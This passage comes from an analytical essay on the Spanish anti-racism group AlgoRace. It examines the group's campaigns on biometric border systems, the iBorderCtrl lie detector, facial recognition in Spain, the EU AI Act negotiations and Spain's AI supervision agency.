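The campaign then reached parliament, where Unidas Podemos sponsored a motion on facial recognition and other biometric systems at the border. The official bulletin of the Congress published it as motion 161/003867 on 15 March 2022. Unidas Podemos was the left-wing junior partner in the coalition government, and the Socialists, the senior partner, held the interior ministry. According to Ouled, the motion urged the government to guarantee that the technical standards for AI at Spanish borders, and for sorting and processing the data, would not produce discriminatory bias by race, gender, age, religion or nationality.

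That is a much smaller request than the manifesto's, because it would keep the smart border and only remove its bias. A good standard could narrow the gap in recognition errors between dark and light faces, but it could not remove the distinction by nationality, because the EES exists to register people who are not EU citizens. Eight months later, AlgoRace's own researchers wrote that debate should not centre on error rates at all. The motion may still have been worth having, since campaigners often settle for what a friendly party can propose.

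Ouled says AlgoRace advised on the motion's "approval", but he doesn't report a vote, and the bulletin he cites shows only that Unidas Podemos tabled the text. The motion's prefix, 161, marks it as one for a committee, not the full chamber, and even a unanimous vote would not have bound the government. The project continued, and the cabinet approved the building works in October 2022. *Fronteras “inteligentes”, democracias negligentes* (Wierzbicka, Forjaz de Lacerda et al., 2026) dates the first working version in Melilla to October 2025. Spain could not have rewritten the main standards alone, because the Commission and eu-LISA, the EU agency that runs the databases, set them for every country.

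### Would a more accurate border be a fairer one?

Valdivia García and Sánchez Monedero concede that biometric error rates have fallen considerably. They complain that no independent EU body evaluates the systems, but they object mainly to the law that the systems enforce, as they do with the fingerprinting of asylum seekers. Better matching protects people from being mistaken for somebody else. It also makes enforcement more certain, and whether that is unjust depends on one's view of the rules. AlgoRace treats free movement as a fundamental right that the asylum rules violate, whereas EU law lets states decide which non-citizens may enter, subject to the right to seek asylum.

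The official case is strongest on overstays. Before the EES, officers had to count days from passport stamps, which smudge and go missing, and no country could know how many visitors had overstayed. The EES can list them, and it also gives travellers who left on time a record that proves it. The National Police and Guardia Civil officers whom Bellio and colleagues interviewed made broader claims, calling the system a reliable solution for migration control and linking it to the fight against drug and people trafficking. Those claims are weaker, because the EES registers only people who come to a crossing with a passport. Sánchez (2026) reports in *Marlaska prometió devolverlos a todos* that in August 2026, with the system in use in Ceuta, thousands of people who had entered irregularly were still in the city three weeks after Spain and Morocco announced their return.

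Crossings have not clearly become faster either. Ceuta opened the summer season, when many people living in Europe travel to North Africa, with a smart border and biometric checks, according to Rincón's *Ceuta se enfrenta desde hoy a la OPE más vigilada y tecnológica* (2026). To speed up the queue at El Tarajal, the crossing between Ceuta and Morocco, the authorities also split it into EU and non-EU travellers, as Libertad Digital's *Ceuta cambia el paso fronterizo con Marruecos* (2026) reports. By July, Médias24's *Les voyageurs à l’épreuve de l’EES* (2026) was reporting that some travellers might wait longer. First-time registration takes longer than a stamp, so queues may shorten once most regular visitors are on file. The lanes divide people by citizenship, so a Spaniard of Moroccan descent can use the EU one.

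### What AlgoRace found at the fence

The 2024 study by Bellio and colleagues is AlgoRace's most substantial original research. The group produced it with EuroMed Rights, a network of 68 Mediterranean organisations, and with funding from the European Artificial Intelligence & Society Fund. In March and April 2024, the researchers held 34 interviews in Ceuta, Melilla and the Canary Islands with police, Frontex staff, lawyers, aid workers and others. They also sent information requests to the interior ministry.

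They expected a high-tech border but found little advanced technology in use. They write that the use of AI was "not explicitly evident yet" in any of the three places. The defence company Thales had won a €2.5 million contract for five surveillance stations in Melilla, with thermal cameras, laser lights and software called Horus. But officers aimed the lasers by hand, and the thermal cameras also picked up animals. The Guardia Civil had bought three Chinese drones with built-in AI functions, yet officers mostly described using drones to support rescues and interceptions at sea. In the Canaries, people involved in rescue saw little use in automatic detection when there were too few ships to send.

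The most damaging errors came from ordinary record-keeping. Officials often failed to properly identify people arriving in small boats and entered wrong details in the databases that track their legal status. Procedures also differed from island to island. Tests for algorithmic bias would not catch errors such as a misspelt name, so demanding better-trained clerks and a quick way to correct files might help these people more than demanding access to source code.

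This evidence does not fit easily with AlgoRace's earlier claim that automated systems were making migration routes more impassable and deadly. The worst recent episode at this border was on 24 June 2022, when at least 37 people died and 70 or more went missing at the Melilla fence. It involved wire, crowds and force on both sides, and happened years before the EES started. Bellio and colleagues do suggest that surveillance could kill, because people hide in the hulls of unstable boats or throw the engine overboard to escape thermal cameras. They do not estimate how often this happens, and the same cameras also alert rescue teams to swimmers. The Guardia Civil credited new equipment with reducing entries at Melilla, but it also credited better relations with Morocco, whose guards stand along the other side of the fence.

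AlgoRace's study calls Ceuta and Melilla "real test laboratories" for new tools, but the same chapter also warns against the image of a fully digital border. Wierzbicka and colleagues, writing for the migration foundation porCausa and the peace-research centre Centre Delàs, cite the study for the figure of 400 million people in the shared matching service. AlgoRace had taken that figure from a report by the organisations Irídia and Novact.

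### The lie detector

AlgoRace's most technical argument about borders predates the group. Sánchez-Monedero (2019) lectured on border technologies in *Tecnologías y política de datos en las fronteras europeas*, two years before AlgoRace formed. He and Lina Dencik of the Data Justice Lab then wrote a 2020 article on iBorderCtrl, a research project that received more than €4.5 million from the EU between 2016 and 2019.

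The project's partners wanted travellers of "good faith" to cross faster. They built an experimental lie detector to find the others, which questioned people about their trip and looked for deceit in tiny movements of the face. They trained its neural network on actors, some of whom were told to lie about things like where they would stay. An actor risks nothing by lying, whereas an honest traveller facing a border guard may be terrified, so accuracy on actors is weak evidence that the system would work on real travellers.

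Sánchez Monedero and Dencik's statistical objection holds even if the detector works as well at the border as it did in the laboratory, where early tests put its accuracy at about 75%. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 travellers lie. The detector would catch 75 of them and wrongly flag a quarter of the 9,900 honest travellers, or 2,475 people. Only about 3% of those flagged would be lying. For even half of them to be lying, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about one in 130 honest travellers, instead of one in four.

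The test would hold up a quarter of honest travellers and wave through 25 of the 100 liars. A defender could say that a flag only leads to a few more questions, and that a group with 3% liars is a better place to look than one with 1%, but that would be a fair defence of a quick and harmless filter, not of this one. Sánchez Monedero went further in the title of a 2019 newspaper article, arguing that mass surveillance fails to detect individuals and instead criminalises groups. The calculation proves the claim about individuals. The claim about groups also requires evidence that the wrong flags fall on some groups more than others, or that only some groups have to take the test. The second condition was met by design, because the project was for non-EU nationals.

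Wierzbicka and colleagues write that the Commission declared iBorderCtrl a success and that several of its industrial partners went on to other EU surveillance projects. Patrick Breyer, then a German Pirate Party member of the European Parliament, sued the EU's research agency for the project's documents, including its ethical and legal assessments. In December 2021 the EU's General Court annulled part of the agency's refusal to release them, but let it protect the partners' commercial interests. Breyer appealed, and the Court of Justice dismissed his appeal in September 2023. The public can therefore read the published results of such research, but has no general right to see the reasoning behind it if companies can call that reasoning commercially sensitive. The EU AI Act later classed lie detectors for border control as high-risk without banning them.

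### Facial recognition away from the border

AlgoRace has had less impact on facial recognition inside Spain. Ouled's 2024 essay lists the group's political work as the border manifesto, the motion, meetings with parties and officials, and support for campaigns on the AI Act, but mentions no separate campaign against cameras in stations, shops or workplaces. There were cases it could have campaigned on. AlgorithmWatch reported in 2020 that the Méndez Álvaro bus station in Madrid had been running live facial recognition since 2016, and few passengers had noticed. The National Police now use a system called ABIS to compare images of suspects with photographs of people they have previously arrested. If officers stop and arrest some groups more readily, members of those groups are more likely to be in the database and to be falsely matched.

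In 2021 Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, fined the supermarket chain Mercadona €2.5 million for scanning the faces of everyone who entered some of its shops in order to spot people whom courts had banned from them. The authority objected to the scanning of thousands of customers who had done nothing wrong, which is close to AlgoRace's complaint about treating whole populations as suspects. Its objection did not depend on error rates differing by race.

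Ouled writes that monitoring software for online exams showed racial bias against Robin Pocornie, a Black student in the Netherlands who had to shine a lamp on her face because the software did not detect her. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights first found grounds to presume discrimination, but in October 2023 it decided that the university had rebutted the presumption, though it faulted how the university had handled her complaint. Ouled's essay appeared nine months later and does not mention the ruling. He adds that Muslim students at Spanish universities report similar trouble because of their headscarves, but he names no university or case. In a 2020 opinion that is more useful to such students, the AEPD said that a university cannot rely on consent to facial recognition unless it offers an equivalent exam without it.

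The largest recent plan brings the technology back to Ceuta and Melilla. Civio's *Spain's national health service will use facial recognition on 170,000 patients* (2025) reports that the public health service there planned to photograph patients and turn each face into a unique code to confirm their identity when they come for care. The service itself rated the initial risk "very high", and Civio describes the data protection analysis as insufficient and inconsistent. The scheme covers all residents, and a mistaken identity in a medical file can hurt any of them, but people who fear the police are the most likely to be kept away from a doctor.

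El Salto describes the subject of Ouled's 2026 book, *La frontera del azar* ("the border of chance"), as institutional racism in the daily control and surveillance of racialised bodies. In the headline of its interview, Ouled says that modern societies see the racialised man as a potential risk. This argument applies to the databases most directly during police stops. The EU-funded purchases that Bellio and colleagues list include €1.67 million of BlueCheck portable fingerprint readers. EU rules from 2019 also allow member states to let police identify a person during a check by searching a shared identity database with a fingerprint or a face.

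That database holds records only of people from outside the EU, so an officer who wants a match has a reason to stop people who look foreign. If the officer stops a Spanish citizen for that reason, the search will return no match, however accurate the reader is, and the database will contain no record of the stop.

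## Its work on the EU AI Act and Spain's AI supervision agency

The EU AI Act, which the European Parliament and the member states adopted in 2024, regulates AI according to its use. It bans a short list of practices, such as scoring people on their social behaviour and then treating them badly in unrelated settings. It classes other uses as high-risk, mostly through Annex III, which covers fields including policing, hiring, welfare and migration. Suppliers of high-risk systems must control risks, check their data, document the design and make human oversight possible. Chatbots and deepfakes carry a lighter duty to inform the public, and most other AI has no special rules.

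The Act applies only to systems that infer from their input how to produce a prediction, recommendation or decision, so it generally excludes programs that only follow handwritten rules. This leaves out the minimum-income simulator and, if Martínez Garay's team is right about the definition, RisCanvi and VioGén too. Much of the Spanish software that AlgoRace criticises would therefore have remained outside the Act even if its requirements had been much stricter.

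Spain held the presidency of the Council of the EU, where national governments meet, in the second half of 2023. It represented them in the "trilogues", the closed negotiations with the Parliament and the Commission that settled the AI Act's text that December. The lead negotiator, Carme Artigas, headed SEDIA, Spain's State Secretariat for Digitalisation and Artificial Intelligence, so Spanish campaigners could lobby an office that took part in the negotiations. But a presidency negotiates from a position the governments have already agreed, and that position included the exceptions for police and borders that campaigners wanted removed.

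### The statements it signed

In AlgoRace's 2022 report, Valdivia García and Sánchez Monedero criticised Article 83 of the European Commission's draft AI Act, which exempted AI already built into the EU's large police and migration databases unless later legislation significantly changed those systems. After that, AlgoRace mostly signed texts that others had written.

The most detailed of these is Access Now's *A civil society statement on fundamental rights*, from the start of the trilogues in mid-2023. Thirteen organisations, including Amnesty International and European Digital Rights, drafted it, and AlgoRace signed it. The European Network Against Racism's *Joint Statement* puts the total at 150 organisations. The signatories wanted a full ban on remote biometric identification in public places, and bans on emotion recognition, predictive policing and the profiling of individual migrants.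 They also wanted every user of a high-risk system, public or private, to assess its effect on fundamental rights before each deployment, involve the people affected and publish the result.

A separate European campaign dealt only with migration. In December 2022, according to Statewatch's *The EU Artifical Intelligence Act must protect people on the move*, more than 160 organisations and 29 individuals signed a joint statement asking the EU to ban the worst uses of AI in migration, class more of the others as high-risk and extend the Act to the EU's own databases. The #ProtectNotSurveil coalition continued this work. Centre for Peace Studies' *A dangerous precedent* lists EuroMed Rights, AlgoRace's partner in the 2024 border study, as a member of the coalition, but does not list AlgoRace.

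AlgoRace also belongs to IA Ciudadana, a coalition of Spanish organisations that addressed the presidency directly. In a statement of 5 October 2023, the coalition repeated most of these demands and objected mainly to a clause that let companies decide whether their own systems were high-risk (IA Ciudadana, 2023).

### What the negotiators adopted

The final ban on remote biometric identification covers only live identification for law enforcement. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, sets out three exceptions. Police may use live identification to look for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may use it to respond to a specific and imminent threat to life or a foreseeable terrorist attack. They may also use it to look for suspects in listed crimes that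 carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. A judge or independent authority must approve each use, though in an emergency police can start without approval and request it within 24 hours. Identifying people from recordings remains lawful as a high-risk use, so the National Police can probably keep using ABIS to identify suspects.

When the Council announced the deal in December 2023, it said that police needed to keep using AI in vital work and to protect sensitive operational data. ARTICLE 19's *EU: AI Act negotiators must not trade away our rights*, an open letter from the last days of the talks, accused governments and security-industry lobbyists of pushing lawmakers to legalise discriminatory police AI. The exception for finding kidnapped children is hard to oppose. The exception for suspects is wider, because police can always find a serious crime to investigate, and a camera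 looking for one suspect has to scan everyone who walks past.

The AI Act bans emotion recognition only in workplaces and education, with an exception for medical or safety reasons. At borders it is allowed under the rules for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Migration, asylum and border control management* lists as a permitted example a system that analyses a traveller's answers and non-verbal responses and gives the officer a credibility indicator. This is close to what iBorderCtrl tried to build. The EU's data protection authorities had asked for a ban on such lie detectors, as the legal scholar Evelien Brouwer notes in Verfassungsblog's *EU’s AI Act and Migration Control. Shortcomings in Safeguarding Fundamental Rights* (2024).

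Annex III lists three other high-risk uses of AI in migration: assessing the risk a traveller poses, helping to examine asylum, visa and residence applications, and detecting or identifying people. The signatories had asked for a ban on individual risk profiling, but the European Commission considers it high-risk and normally lawful for a system to use nationality in ranking visa applicants by their predicted chance of overstaying. The signatories also wanted to ban predictive systems that authorities use to stop people moving, but forecasts of migration flows that identify nobody are not even high-risk. AI in a surveillance tower is high-risk if it alerts a border patrol to people approaching, but not if it serves only search and rescue. Much of the equipment that AlgoRace's researchers found at Spain's southern border is used for both border control and rescue, so it would be high-risk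 if the Guardia Civil added automatic detection to it.

The ban on predicting crime is also narrow, covering only predictions about an individual that rest solely on profiling or personality traits. RisCanvi also uses a prisoner's criminal record and staff interviews, so it would probably fall outside the ban even if it counted as AI. Software such as PredPol falls outside it too, because it forecasts places rather than people.

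Campaigners did better on impact assessments, which were missing from the Commission's proposal. Article 27 now requires them from public bodies, private providers of public services, and users of AI for credit scoring and for life and health insurance. But most private employers are exempt, and nobody has to publish the full assessment or involve the people affected. The Act also lets any person or organisation complain to a national authority and gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions. Both provisions resemble demands in the 2023 statement.

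### The closed register and the large databases

The Act creates an EU database in which suppliers and public authorities must register high-risk systems. The signatories wanted no exemption for police and migration authorities. Article 49 of the Act puts these authorities' systems in a secure section that only the European Commission and certain national authorities can access. Entries there are also shorter and don't have to include a summary of the authority's impact assessment.

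Confidentiality is a good reason to hide whom the police are looking for, but a much weaker reason to hide that an asylum office uses software to guess an applicant's origin from recorded speech. The applicant may need that fact to challenge a refusal, and the right to an explanation helps only someone who already suspects that a machine was involved. Brouwer also points to a gap in the rule that two people must normally confirm a biometric identification before anyone acts on it. National or EU lawmakers who consider this requirement disproportionate can exempt police and border authorities from it, but the Act does not say when it would be disproportionate.

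The exemption in Article 83, which AlgoRace attacked in 2022, became a delay in *Article 111* of the Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu). AI components that enter service in the EU's large databases before 2 August 2027 must comply with the Act by 31 December 2030. Agencies can still use these components for years without meeting the high-risk rules, but no longer indefinitely. Brouwer writes that the ban on live facial recognition will apply to these databases only by 2031. The text doesn't support that reading, because the delay is "without prejudice" to the banned practices, which have been illegal since February 2025.

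The harm from the delay depends on how much AI the databases contain. In late 2024 Brouwer found that ETIAS, the planned travel permit, did not yet involve AI, although eu-LISA had suggested using machine learning to detect suspicious applications. The August 2027 cut-off gives agencies some reason to install such tools early. AlgoRace was right about the article, and its objection appeared two years before the final text. But Privacy International's *Joint statement* shows that the migration statement of December 2022 included the same demand, and nothing links the change to AlgoRace in particular.

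In 2024 Ouled judged the law imperfect but useful. That seems fair for AI in general, but most of the law's benefits for migrants have yet to arrive, and in 2026 the EU postponed them further.

### The 2026 amendments

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the AI Act, in November 2025, and it took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duties for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as 2 December 2027 and lists migration among the fields affected. A public authority that starts using a high-risk system before then has until August 2030 to comply, unless a significant change to the system's design brings the duties forward. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*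 (2026) attributes the postponement to delays in technical standards and national supervisors, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. The people these systems assess will bear the consequences of a delay they did not cause, although companies can reasonably object to having to meet standards that nobody has written.

The clause that IA Ciudadana had compared to a wolf guarding hens survived the 2023 negotiations in a weaker form. It lets a supplier declare that an Annex III system poses no significant risk, provided that the system does not profile people and the supplier registers the declaration. A proposal in the Omnibus talks would have abolished that registration. More than 50 organisations and experts objected, as CADE's *Open letter urges EU lawmakers to retain AI Act transparency safeguard* reports, and the amended Act still requires registration. Lafede.cat, AlgoRace's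 ally since the border manifesto, signed Amnesty International's *Open Letter*, a wider appeal against weakening the law.

Another amendment could help to test AlgoRace's claims. The original Act let suppliers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, including ethnic origin, when they strictly needed it to find and correct bias. The new Article 4a extends this permission to the bodies that use those systems and to other AI. Dribia's audit of RisCanvi could compare error rates by nationality, but that does not show how the program treats Spanish citizens who are Roma or Black. An auditor of an AI system could now compare error rates by ethnicity, under strict safeguards, if the authority agreed. The article does not require anyone to do so, and people with reason to distrust the police may not want an agency to record their ethnicity.

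### A place in the supervision agency

AlgoRace was one of seven groups that launched *Organizaciones de la sociedad civil reclamamos nuestra participación* (2022), an open letter about AESIA, the Spanish Agency for the Supervision of Artificial Intelligence. The other six were Lafede.cat, Civio, Fundación Éticas, Algorights, Komons and an observatory on work and algorithms. About fifty others signed, including European Digital Rights, archivists, parents' associations and a Barcelona taxi drivers' association. They wanted civil society to help design the agency and set its aims. They also asked for the agency to be independent in structure and membership, and for formal channels to the government. The letter mentions discriminatory effects once and never mentions racism or migration, which may explain why such varied groups signed it.

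IA Ciudadana first met SEDIA in September 2022 and had 16 member organisations a year later. A civil-society submission on the government's Portal de la Transparencia describes that meeting and another in May 2023. Civio probably wrote it, since the author mentions being in litigation over source code. The groups had asked for a say in AESIA, the agency that would police algorithms. SEDIA instead promised to develop an Observatory of the Social Impact of Algorithms, which would study them under AESIA and give civil society direct and formal participation.

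Even that offer seems to have produced no observatory. The submission, written after the second meeting, still lists creating it as a demand. The government's May 2026 presentation of its AI policy, La Moncloa's *Buen uso y gobernanza de la IA* (2026), mentions an observatory of digital rights but not this one. The meetings show that officials listened to a coalition that included AlgoRace, but the only result on record is a promise reported by the campaigners.

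AESIA is based in A Coruña, Galicia. The government approved its statute in August 2023 and made the head of SEDIA its president, with a director in charge of daily work. Council for Transparency and Good Governance (2026) names Alberto Gago as the director. Having the head of SEDIA as president falls short of the independence the letter demanded. SEDIA's ministry also promotes the AI industry, which weakens the argument ministers can make that elected governments should be accountable for their agencies. The presentation that describes AESIA as an "arbiter" also advertises more than €1.5 billion for deploying AI. The Act requires supervisors to use their powers independently. AESIA was also slow to start, and La Marea (2025) reported in March 2025 that it was not yet fully operating.

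### The lost bill and the missing register

AESIA's power to impose penalties depends on national legislation. The EU Act sets the maximum fines, up to €35 million or 7% of turnover for banned practices, but each country must name its authorities and create a procedure for imposing penalties. Spain's cabinet approved a draft law in March 2025, and the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública (2025) announced that it would follow the urgent procedure. The public had until 26 March to comment, according to ESMARTCITY (2025). The bill did not reach parliament until the following spring. Congress sent it to committee on 8 June 2026, according to *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza* (Congreso de los Diputados, 2026), a dossier by the parliament's researchers.

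It almost certainly got no further. Civio's *Estas son las leyes en tramitación que caen* (2026) reports that more than 300 proposed laws lapsed when parliament was dissolved for the election of 29 November, and that each will have to start again in the new parliament.

The bill would have made the data protection authority, the AEPD, the main supervisor of AI in migration and biometric identification, which is AlgoRace's main subject. AlgoRace had spent years seeking a voice in a different body, the AI supervision agency. The government's presentation of the bill also describes no formal role for civil society. The bill's failure may suit the coalition in one respect, because police can use the exceptions to the ban on live facial recognition only where national law authorises them. Unless another Spanish law does so, the ban in Spain has no exceptions for now.

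The bill would also have created an inventory of AI systems in central government, which is similar to the public register the coalition wanted but narrower. In its submission on the Portal de la Transparencia, the coalition asked for a register of all automated decision systems in public administration, including those that only apply rules, with technical information, test cases and access to source code. Depending on how it defined AI, the bill's inventory could have omitted BOSCO (the electricity-discount program) and the minimum-income simulator. It would have omitted RisCanvi and the Basque police questionnaire under any definition, because they are outside central government. It is unclear from the presentation whether the public could have read the inventory.

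Officials have a fair objection to the broadest version of the register, since almost every form on a government website applies some rule automatically. They could address this by listing only programs that help decide a person's rights, benefits or liberty. The people who wrote the submission had asked about more than a dozen systems and received refusals on grounds ranging from intellectual property to national security. The Supreme Court's 2025 BOSCO judgment strengthened the position of people who request a program's code, but they still need to know that the program exists.

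In March 2025 La Marea found no national register of automated systems, but some regional governments had moved further. Valencian law already required the authorities to publish their automated systems, the Basque Country had taken first steps, and Catalonia had published information sheets on some of its algorithms. Catalonia and the Basque Country run their own prisons and much of their own policing, so a regional register could cover several of the systems AlgoRace has criticised, though not those used at the border, which is the responsibility of the central government and the EU.
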